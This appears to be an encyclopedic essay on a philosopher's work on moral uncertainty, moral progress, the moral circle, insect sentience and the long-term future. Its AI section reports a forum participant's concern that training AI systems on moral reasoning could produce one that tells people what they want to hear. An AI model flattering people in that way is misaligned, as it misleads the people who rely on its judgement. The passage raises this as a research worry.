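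Adding up the credence of all the theories that condemn a practice would fix this, because splitting a theory leaves the total unchanged. But it would not help if the theories agree for a bad reason. Ruiz argued in his Barcelona thesis that particular societies push their members towards impartial values. If the philosophers behind several theories grew up in such societies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach it independently.

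The word "any" in Ruiz's test creates a separate problem. Under some theories, abortion is killing a person, and under others, banning it gravely violates women's rights. Ruiz applies his test to allowing a situation to continue as well as to acting, so a policymaker would have to pause before either permitting or prohibiting abortion. To decide, they would have to weigh one wrong against the other.

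The rule still requires some comparison between theories. Each theory only has to classify a practice as an atrocity or not by its own standards, which might be possible even for a theory that only ranks options. But these classifications are useful only if "atrocity" means something similar in each theory. Otherwise, a strict theory on which every lie is monstrous would count as much as one on which only genocide is an atrocity. Judging whether drawbacks are small or gains are minor also requires comparison. It is easy to call the pleasure of eating meat minor, but some theories hold that states have special duties to their own citizens, and on those theories open borders could have a serious moral drawback. Deciding that this drawback is small next to the benefit to migrants requires weighing the values of different theories against each other.

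Because the rule is so coarse, it offers some protection against swamping. A single theory with astronomical stakes can make the policymaker pause, but cannot settle the matter alone. This is more cautious than Ruiz's 2022 position, on which the mere possibility that consequentialism was true was enough to require veganism. The drawback is that the rule may miss a real catastrophe that only one theory recognises.

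Ruiz wants the rule to identify atrocities that most people don't yet recognize. He says that the most plausible moral theories condemned slavery almost unanimously, but he is judging by theories that philosophers find plausible now. A policymaker in 1700 who consulted respectable opinion would have found plenty of defences of slavery. The rule's results depend on which theories its user considers, and the essay gives no method for choosing them.

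Ruiz kept a narrower version of the precautionary idea. In his July 2026 summary of his journal article, he suggests that we may need provisional protections for invertebrates, and possibly for digital minds, before we are certain of their moral status.

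## Moral progress and the limits of the expanding circle

Ruiz began his forum series in 2023 with *PhD on Moral Progress*, which is mostly a review of others' work. In the second post, from February 2024, he replies to the error theorist and other sceptics about progress, distinguishes several kinds of progress and asks how much moral philosophy has contributed. He left the history and mechanisms of progress for a later post.

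### Moral and social progress

Ruiz reserves "moral progress" in the strict sense for deliberate advances in moral thinking, such as formulating the concept of rights or applying moral reasoning to a new problem. He uses "social progress" for improvements that come from wealth, technology or institutions without anyone aiming at a moral result, such as when people become less violent because their society has grown richer.

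Others draw the line elsewhere. In *Moral progress: Recent developments*, a survey of the field, Hanno Sauer, Charlie Blunden and colleagues (2021) note that some philosophers count any morally desirable change. Buchanan and Powell, whose 2018 book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* is the background to most recent discussion, count a change only if it comes at least partly from people using or improving their moral capacities. A tyrant's death from cancer is good news, but on their view it isn't moral progress. Ruiz's strict sense is tighter still, because a person who finally acts on an old conviction uses a moral capacity without adding anything to moral thought. (He puts such cases under a separate heading, progress in practices as opposed to beliefs.)

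He thinks social progress has mattered more so far, and his main reason is that the philosophy behind the great reforms was so simple. He finds the same argument behind the abolition of slavery, women's rights, cosmopolitanism, animal rights and longtermism:

1. We should treat A and B equally unless there is a morally relevant difference between them.
2. There is no morally relevant difference between them.
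3. So we should treat A and B equally.

Ruiz says that moral progress took centuries, even if it looks easy, because most people never considered the position of slaves, women or foreigners, and those in power benefited from the arrangement. When challenged, they claimed that the other group was inferior and presented this prejudice as science, which took a long time to refute.

The argument is short, but premise 2 can take a lot of philosophy to defend. Defenders of slavery relied on false factual claims, which evidence could eventually defeat. But animals really do differ from humans in their mental abilities, so someone has to show that the difference doesn't matter. Peter Singer tried to do this by pointing out that some severely disabled people are less capable of rational thought than some animals, and nobody thinks these people's suffering counts for less. An argument's simplicity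 also doesn't show that it had little influence, since simple arguments are the ones that spread. Ruiz grants that Locke, Kant, Mill, Marx and Hayek had an enormous effect on the world. *The dynamics of moral progress*, which also treats social and economic conditions as the main driver of moral progress, describes changes in belief and in institutions as deeply intertwined. If so, it will be hard to say how much either contributed.

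Ruiz expects moral philosophy to matter more in the future. When a commenter asked why, he pointed to population ethics and to increasingly complicated thought experiments, which test the limits of our moral intuitions and may need a more systematic approach. The commenter replied that solving a hard problem doesn't necessarily contribute much to society's progress. Ruiz agreed that this had been true so far, but thought that once societies have made the easy reforms, work on questions such as our duties to wild animals will look more worthwhile.

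He takes another reason for promoting moral progress from a talk by the philosopher Toby Ord. If every kind of progress speeds up equally, people enjoy its benefits sooner but also reach dangerous technologies sooner, and humanity's total welfare may be no higher. It would be better to speed up the protective kinds, including improvements in norms and institutions, so that they arrive before the dangerous technologies.

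### The factory farming objection

In the February post, Ruiz says that people who share liberal values but doubt that the world has become more liberal are empirically misinformed, and refers them to Steven Pinker, Hans Rosling and World Bank data. A commenter, Arturo Macias, objected that people become better at oppression as they become more powerful. Europeans in the 17th century produced the Glorious Revolution and also expanded the Atlantic slave trade, and animal farming may since have cancelled out the human gains.

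Ruiz credited Macias in the post and conceded the point, saying he had no real counterargument. By his figures, humans kill 56 billion farmed animals a year. He thinks the harm probably outweighs the good even if animal suffering counts for a thousandth of human suffering. At that rate, 56 billion animals are equivalent to 56 million people, which is close to the number who die each year from all causes.

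His one reservation is that people have not become crueller. They have always killed animals, and technology has multiplied the effect, so he would call this social regress, not moral regress in the narrow sense. That distinction is consistent, but it also means that gains from technology can't count as moral progress, and much of the evidence from Pinker and Rosling concerns such gains. This leaves only the claim that some people's moral beliefs have improved, which is much weaker than the optimistic story he began with.

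### Insects and the size of the circle

In June 2024, after three conferences, Ruiz extended the arithmetic in a more personal forum post about the anxiety that invertebrate and AI sentience had caused him. The idea of a "moral circle explosion" comes from the philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose work Ruiz recommends. In *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), Sebo argues that humans should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings, because many kinds of being might have moral standing and humans can now affect so many of them.

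In the post, Ruiz starts from the principle that a unit of suffering matters equally wherever, whenever and to whomever it happens. He then asks how likely insects are to be sentient, how many there are and how much they suffer. He cites a 2022 review by Gibbons and colleagues that found strong evidence of pain in flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites. He treats 1% as a conservative credence in insect sentience and puts his own above 10% for some species. About 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any time. If each has a 1% chance of being sentient and, if sentient, counts for a thousandth of a person, their expected moral weight equals that of 10¹⁹ × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the human population.

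Ruiz argues that readers don't need to be utilitarians to be worried. Almost every moral theory gives some weight to extreme suffering, and with numbers this large, a small weight is enough. Readers don't need to be moral realists either. Ruiz says here that he is not one "in a strong sense", which states his view more plainly than anything in the February post.

Towards the end he considers that he might be wrong, and that perhaps the credence should be only 0.01% and an insect with 100,000 neurons feels only 0.0001% of the pain that a human can. He thinks this would let us deprioritise invertebrates, though he doubts the true numbers are so low. But 10¹⁹ insects × 0.0001 × 0.000001 is still equivalent to a billion humans, about an eighth of humanity. The pain figure isn't extreme either, since it is roughly the ratio of the insect's neurons to a human's 86 billion, and Ruiz warns that neuron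 counts may be a poor guide to suffering.

The same reasoning led him to conclusions he found frightening. If most wild animals have lives that are worse than nothing, a utilitarian might want to end all life, or to fill the universe with tiny, happy minds. He rejects ending life as a first reaction that we should be able to improve on, and treats filling the universe with happy minds as the apparent endpoint of his own theory. He continued to divide his donations among global health, animals and the long-term future, and admitted that he had no principled way to choose the shares.

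Several readers sympathised, but not all of them agreed that large numbers should determine priorities. One, who rejects hedonistic utilitarianism, could not dismiss the possibility that insects suffer. If they had a 1% chance of being sentient, he would avoid eating them or donate to an insect welfare group, but he could not devote his career to something with a 99% chance of being almost useless. Another asked whether it would be better for humans to die out before they spread suffering through space. Ruiz answered that this depends on whether humanity can improve its effect on the world, which factory farming may currently make negative. A third pointed out that Ruiz had put the chance of AI sentience below 1% while calling himself very uncertain, and Ruiz removed the number.

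In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong criticise recent books by Sebo and others. The books recommend fairly conservative measures, but their principles could rank human interests very low. Ruiz's 2024 post does not play down the radical implications. Its conclusions depend much less on whether insects are inside the moral circle than on how much each insect counts, which the familiar image of a circle does not show.

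### Width and depth

In the July 2026 article, Ruiz criticizes the theory that moral progress consists primarily in extending moral concern to more beings. His first objection is that the theory is too coarse because, according to his summary, it conflates which beings count (the circle's width) with how much their interests count (its depth).

Ruiz uses "cylinder" for a view that gives equal weight to the interests of every being in the moral circle, and he associates it with Singer. He uses "cone" for a view that gives some of them less weight, and associates it with the philosopher Shelly Kagan and with most ordinary people. For example, a cylinder society might give the interests of you, a stranger in another country, a pig and a bee a weight of 1 each, while a cone society gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Both circles include all four beings, but the two societies can judge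 the same practice differently. If a practice benefits you by 1 unit and harms the bee by 50, the cylinder society counts a net loss of 49 units and should stop. The cone society counts a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5, so it should continue.

Ruiz points out that few societies treated women like rocks, with no moral standing at all, so much of what people call the expansion of the circle gave more weight to those already inside it. He adds that people have given some beings, such as swarms of insects or enemy soldiers, negative weight, regarding their destruction as good in itself. Coming to regard an enemy with indifference would then be an improvement, even though it would not bring anyone into the circle.

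Singer has a partial defence. He describes the circle as containing the beings whose interests people value much as they value their own. On that definition, the cone society has only one being in its circle, you, and the cylinder society has four, so the theory distinguishes them. But it doesn't capture improvement short of equality. If the cone society raised the pig from 0.1 to 0.5, the pig would still be outside the circle.

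Historians also can't judge the depth of a society's moral concern from its behaviour alone. As Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle* explains, Singer's principle of equal consideration allows unequal treatment. Equally strong interests count equally, but an elephant may have more at stake than an ant because it can suffer more intensely and for longer. A society that does a hundredth as much for the bee may be discounting the bee's interests, or may think they are a hundredth the size.

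The cone also combines two views that someone can hold separately: favouring your own family and ranking people above pigs. Ruiz says that moral weight falls as we move away from ourselves and our families towards strangers and animals. Kagan's ranking depends on mental capacities, so a foreigner counts as much as a neighbour.

The idea that moral concern comes in degrees is old. William Lecky, who wrote about the expanding circle in 1869, observed that concern usually weakens from family to compatriots to strangers. Psychologists also measure moral concern by degree. *Moral expansiveness short form*, a 2018 paper, describes Singer's original circle as in-or-out and uses a graded scale instead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Moral circles* had already discussed degrees and dimensions of concern. Ruiz's contribution is to use the distinction between in-or-out and graded concern against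 a theory of history, and to illustrate the problem clearly.

### What the circle leaves out

Ruiz thinks his second criticism is more damaging. Even with depth added, the circle omits many changes that look like moral progress:

- Societies stop condemning harmless things, such as interracial relationships and homosexuality, and start condemning harmful things they used to ignore, such as casual sexual harassment.
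- They develop better concepts, for example of consent, or move from purely retributive justice towards restorative justice.
- They find better ways to reflect, by letting more people take part in decisions or by trying out new ways of living on a small scale.
- They care less about honour and purity and more about harm and freedom.
- They stop blaming those who can't be responsible for what they do. Europeans used to put animals on trial.
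- They build institutions, such as whistleblower protections, so that decent conduct no longer depends on heroism.

Ruiz thinks the moral circle should sometimes shrink, a point borrowed from an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. *The Narrowing Circle* summarises that essay for forum readers. Gwern argues that modern people have shifted their concern as much as they have widened it, because they give less of it to ancestors, gods and sacred objects than earlier societies did. Ruiz thinks some of these contractions were improvements.

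Most of the list was already in the literature. Buchanan and Powell's typology has ten kinds of progress, including better concepts, better reasoning, better compliance with norms, and both dropping and adding prohibitions. They also argue that moral progress can't be reduced to a single type. Sauer's *Butchering Benevolence: Moral Progress Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2019), published in the same journal as Ruiz's article, recommends pursuing other kinds of progress where human psychology makes expansion difficult, and designing institutions that work around our limited sympathy. Sauer went further in a 2023 book, separately discussing the contracting circle, animal trials and improper expansions such as treating corporations as people. He also noted that people who dehumanise an outgroup tend to see it as vicious, which is close to Ruiz's idea of negative weight.

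Unlike Ruiz's list, Sauer's gives a central place to welfare and liberty. Sauer complains that recent theorists say surprisingly little about people becoming healthier, richer and safer, and he counts these gains as moral progress because cooperation guided by values produced them. Ruiz would probably call many of them social rather than moral progress. But he has changed how he distinguishes the two since 2024, when he defined strict moral progress as advances in ethical thought. A whistleblower law can count as moral progress on the 2026 list even if the people who wrote it had no new moral ideas.

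### One standard or several

Ruiz's main addition to the earlier typologies is a dilemma for anyone who wants to keep the expanding circle as a complete theory of moral progress. If "expanding the circle" means giving moral standing to beings who had none, it leaves out everything on the list. If its meaning is broad enough to cover the list, it becomes another name for moral progress and explains nothing. He concludes that inclusion is one important kind of progress among several.

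An intermediate reading defines moral progress as giving every affected being's interests due weight, with equal weight for equal interests. On this reading, bans on homosexuality should go because they hurt gay people and protect nobody. The concept of sexual harassment helps people notice a harm they had overlooked, and whistleblower laws help prevent harm. Sacred objects are excluded from moral concern because they have no interests. This reading covers most of the list, and it is substantive, since many people would reject it. Someone who believes that criminals deserve to suffer, for instance, can give a prisoner's interests full weight and still want the suffering.

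The derivation fails when the mistake isn't about whose interests matter. A mother might love her gay son as much as herself and still try to keep him from having relationships because she believes they will damn him. She already gives his interests full weight. If she later changes her mind, a defender of the derivation can count this as an expansion of the circle only by saying that proper regard for someone includes true beliefs about right and wrong and about what is good for them. Those true beliefs then provide most of the explanation, and Ruiz's dilemma applies again.

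In practice, this question may not need an answer. Anthis and Paez (2021) argue in *Moral circle expansion* that working to expand the moral circle is a promising way to improve the far future, because so many sentient beings suffer for lack of moral consideration. That could be true even if inclusion is only one kind of moral progress.

Pluralism is an odd fit for Ruiz, who leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism. On that theory, every item on the list is an improvement only because it leads to less suffering or more pleasure. The items still differ, but only in the way vaccines and sewers do, since both count as progress in health for the same reason. Buchanan and Powell make the much stronger claim that the types are irreducible. In his summary, Ruiz calls his account pluralist but doesn't say which kind of pluralism he means. He could consistently be a pluralist about how societies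 improve and a utilitarian about what improvement is, particularly as he wants a theory of progress that people with other moral views can use.

But then he needs to explain to those people why the items belong on the list. He objects to the broad reading of the circle because it doesn't explain what the different changes have in common, but a bare list doesn't explain that either. Many of the entries already assume that the change was an improvement, by calling the old prohibitions unjust or the new concepts more adequate. The shift from purity to freedom is the hardest to defend, because a religious conservative could accept every fact about it and still call it decline. Ruiz discussed this opponent in February 2024 under the name "Illiberal Skeptic", but said he had not yet written much on why the position is wrong. He relied on the fact that most English-speaking political philosophers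 reject politics founded on one account of the good life. That is a reason not to impose purity by law, but it leaves open whether purity matters.

Ruiz could appeal to agreement between moral theories, as his precautionary rule does. This works well for abolition but less well for honour and tradition, on which the theories disagree. Sauer and colleagues report the complaint that theorists who start from examples most people accept take the status quo for granted and may reinforce Eurocentric ideas. Ruiz had a related worry in 2024, since colonial powers justified conquest as bringing progress to barbarians. He replied that judging one society better than another gives nobody the right to impose anything on the other, and he favours a strong presumption against foreign intervention by force. This limits the damage a mistaken judgement can do, but it doesn't help anyone identify the mistake.

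In 2023 Ruiz called a substantive normative conception of progress the philosophical core of his project, but said in *PhD on Moral Progress* that it wasn't ready. The 2026 article makes a good case that such a conception must cover more than inclusion. He has yet to publish a standard for deciding what else it should cover.

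## Views on AI and the long-term future

Ruiz has written about AI mostly in forum comments. The earliest are under *PhD on Moral Progress*, his 2023 reading list. A reader asked how likely it was that civilisation would be better equipped in a hundred years to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Slowing AI would allow more time for that but might also let malicious actors catch up in destructive technology. Ruiz gave his opinion "as a layman on AI".

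Ruiz wanted to shift effort from capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) to safety, without stopping work on capabilities, and to shift it back once researchers had worked out alignment. This follows Toby Ord's idea of speeding up protective kinds of progress first. He thought technical alignment was the bottleneck, either because too few people worked on it or because people weren't clever enough, and he hoped language models could help. Developers would have to build these models slowly and carefully, and use them for alignment research before anyone built a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.

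He also considered runaway AI a bigger risk than malicious actors catching up. He was unsure how much bigger, partly because he didn't know how well Chinese labs were doing, and he suggested that somebody roughly quantify the trade-off.

The hope that language models could do alignment research depends on their becoming good enough to do it before they become dangerous, and on someone being able to check what they produce.

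Another reader of the 2023 post wanted research on AI systems whose values would keep improving. Ruiz replied that AI was beyond the scope of his project and that he had no new insights about alignment, but said he would be excited to see social scientists and computer modellers apply theories of cultural evolution to the problem, so that an AI system's values could develop over time.

He has no known posts about alignment on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much of the informal debate takes place. The closest essay in his newsletter, The Moral Circle, is *Live like you only have 10 years left*, a reply to a friend's *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*. Ruiz writes that AI could bring abundance, end disease and greatly extend lives, or could wipe out all life on Earth, and that there may be little time to align AGI. The tone is more urgent than in 2023, but the essay is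 about how to spend your time and makes no technical proposals. He told one commenter that his advice would be very different if he worked on AI safety directly.

In the same discussion, he said he could have more impact by changing moral beliefs, for example about insects or digital minds, than by writing on niche technical subjects. This is in tension with the title, because in 2024 he had written that a ban on factory farming could take decades, and a shift in how people see digital minds may be no faster. In the essay, his friend defends slowness partly because it makes people more willing to take on uncertain projects that would succeed on longer timelines, and a doctorate on moral progress looks like such a project.

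In 2026 Ruiz also commented on a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, but only to say how he interpreted it.

### Moral theory made by machines

In February 2024, Ruiz predicted that AI systems would help produce most new moral theories and thought experiments. He thinks the remaining problems may be too intricate for people to solve unaided. An AI system could run through a vast number of variations on a thought experiment in seconds and check whether a principle gives consistent verdicts. It could also apply reflective equilibrium, a standard method in ethics of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

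Ruiz expects people to find many of the resulting theories ridiculous. He says some will be, but others will only seem so because biology and culture have shaped our intuitions and taboos. His example is the Repugnant Conclusion in population ethics. A world of 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each contains 1 trillion units of welfare. A world of 2 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, contains 2 trillion, so a theory that adds up welfare ranks it higher. Most people recoil at this conclusion, but Ruiz thinks it might be true. He says the hard part will be separating good theories from bad ones, and he isn't sure whether AI systems or philosophers will do it.

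He doesn't say how they would do it either, and his other views rule out the easiest answers. Consistency isn't enough, since "only my own pleasure matters" can be as consistent as utilitarianism. Reflective equilibrium uses our judgements about cases as evidence, but Ruiz has argued since his Barcelona thesis that evolution and culture make many of those judgements unreliable. If a theory contradicts them, either the theory or the judgements could be wrong. His own conclusion about filling the universe with happy minds, which he reached without AI, had already raised this problem.

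The problem came up again in 2026 in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, in exchanges that did not involve Ruiz. Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, saw no strong reason why an AI system couldn't reason morally as humans do. But he pointed out that a skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers to train on. People often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, so training might produce a system that tells them what they want to hear.

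Another participant feared that AI could slow philosophy down by getting better at inventing plausible arguments and persuading people of them than at finding sound ones. Someone replied that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophy needs only thinking and no slow experiments, and that AI systems had seemed pretty good at it so far. AI could increase the volume of philosophical work in either case. But if AI systems produce a thousand new moral theories a year and nobody can tell which are sound, philosophers will have more to read without necessarily knowing more. Agreement among several AI systems would be weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because they learn from much the same human writing.

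Ruiz guesses that by 2100 people may want to act on answers to questions about population ethics, wild animals and digital beings, which would give moral theory practical effects outside academia.

### The island and the ship

Ruiz's fullest statement about the long-term future is a question he put to Moorhouse in the same thread. The forum had set aside a week for Forethought's essays, starting on 20 April 2026 (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) introduces the essays, which argue that people who care about the long term should try to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as well as prevent extinction.

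How much there is to gain depends on how hard it is to reach a very good future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a "eutopia" as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. In their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they list three things that would help: a large and close island, good navigation, or small boats sent out so that not everyone has to arrive.

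On an "easygoing" view, a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best. A future in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in peace, with little animal suffering and a restored natural world, might count as about as good as things get. On a "fussy" view, that future could still miss most of the value that was possible, for instance because it is confined to one solar system or has the wrong policy on digital minds.

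Forethought's essay concludes that most plausible views are fussy. One of its models treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, so one serious mistake is enough to lose most of the value. If four factors are 0.9 and the fifth is 0.1, the average is 0.74, but the product is only about 0.07.

Ruiz accepts this. In another forum comment, on why longtermists might work on things other than extinction, he used the distinction himself. If you are fussy, he wrote, humanity could survive and still miss most of the achievable value, and early decisions about digital minds, space settlement and which values AI amplifies might be hard to undo. (He added that he might be biased by having just reread the essays.)

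But he prefers a different picture, in which society is the ship, already drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. He thinks people should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions. It will probably never reach the island, though it may reach what he calls a local optimum, a state better than anything nearby but not the best overall. He argues that heading for the island would probably fail too, since the essays themselves express doubt that most people will converge on the right values, or that trade between people with different values will make up for the lack of convergence. He therefore suggests choosing the course that brings reliable improvements along the way.

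He calls his own version of this "moral niche construction", by which he means deliberately reshaping institutions, technologies and human psychology to move society towards better states. In biology, niche construction is when organisms change the environment in which they and their descendants live, as beavers do by building dams. The idea fits his view that technologies, from shipbuilding to future AI, drive moral progress and regress more than ideologies do. It also blurs his earlier distinction between moral and social progress, since people would be deliberately changing material conditions for moral reasons.

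Ruiz mentions "AI moral decisionmakers", alongside biological enhancement, as a means of changing our moral psychology, but he doesn't say how much they would decide and has yet to publish a full account of the idea. People could reject an AI adviser's theory if it looked absurd, but an AI with real authority would act on it, so someone would have to separate good theories from bad ones before giving it that authority. Ruiz also warned in 2024 that technologies such as AGI affect our moral beliefs in ways we can't yet predict, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use them to improve those beliefs.

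### Which course a utilitarian should choose

Suppose, using invented numbers, that improving the ship leads to a good state worth 60. Aiming at the ideal has a 10% chance of success, and failure leaves the world at 10. If the ideal is worth 100, aiming at it has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so improving the ship is much better. If the ideal is worth 1,000, the expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 109, so aiming at the ideal is better, even though it still fails nine times out of ten. The two options have equal expected value when the ideal is worth 510.

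Ruiz leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism, which puts the ideal far above 510. On that theory, a future with twice as many lives of the same kinds is twice as good. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, according to Forethought's essay, so on a view like this an excellent civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best future. The essay also notes the uncomfortable implication that, on such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system. Ruiz asked whether the case for the island was "akin to fanaticism". Critics make that charge against theories that let tiny chances of enormous value dominate a decision, and the theory he leans towards is one of their main targets.

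Moorhouse agreed with much of what Ruiz said. He granted that the island image was confusing, because life on the ship matters whether or not it arrives, the line between success and failure may not be sharp, and the value of the voyage may depend on the route. He also thought it plausible that maximising the chance of a great future could be a bad strategy, for example if it meant concentrating power and hoping that whoever held it chose well. He said Forethought's advice to consider whether an action makes great futures more likely was only a rule of thumb, since this is often a good guide to expected value.

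He then distinguished the option with the highest expected value from the right one, since someone could accept that the long shot has more expected value and still think it wrong to take it. This distinction helps many people, but it doesn't help Ruiz much, because utilitarians usually hold that the right action is the one with the highest expected value. He could appeal to moral uncertainty, since he only leans towards utilitarianism. But Forethought argues in its essay that the most plausible ways of comparing theories under moral uncertainty tend to give views with no upper limit on value more influence over choices between good futures, so this appeal may not justify rejecting the long shot.

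Moorhouse hoped that the two courses would be similar in practice, and gave the example of concentrated power, which looks bad for both. In the invented numbers, failure then needn't leave the world at 10. Even if the ideal is worth only 100, a society that aims at it and still ends up at 55 when it misses gets 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 55 = 59.5, almost the same as from improving the ship.

The similarity can also support Ruiz's view. A society with better institutions and judgement might reach the island without aiming for it. If improving the ship brings a 6% chance of an ideal worth 1,000 and otherwise leads to an outcome worth 60, its expected value is 0.06 × 1,000 + 0.94 × 60 = 116.4, more than the 109 from aiming directly. This is probably the best utilitarian defence of improving the ship, but it gives up part of Ruiz's argument. The more valuable the ideal, the less the 60 matters and the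 more the choice depends on which course is more likely to reach the ideal.

MacAskill himself recommends something similar. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he advises against pursuing one narrow picture of the best future and favours "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Ruiz's ship and MacAskill's viatopia would probably require many of the same reforms, but Ruiz is willing to settle in a good region rather than continue towards a near-best future.

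Ruiz said Moorhouse had put the question better than he had, but he didn't take for granted that the two courses would lead in the same direction. He recommended *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, in which the philosopher Gerald Gaus discusses cases where the nearest good state lies in the opposite direction from the best one, so that each improvement to the present takes society further from the ideal.

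Ruiz had suggested looking for local optima that are resilient as well as good. Resilience protects a society from getting worse, but it can also make further improvement difficult. In 2024 he warned against locking in today's values, arguing that we are probably committing atrocities we haven't noticed. Moral niche construction would therefore have to build institutions that resist decline but stay open to changes that look wrong to the people living under them. For a utilitarian who expects the best future to look strange, openness is the more important requirement, and Ruiz hasn't yet explained how to meet it.
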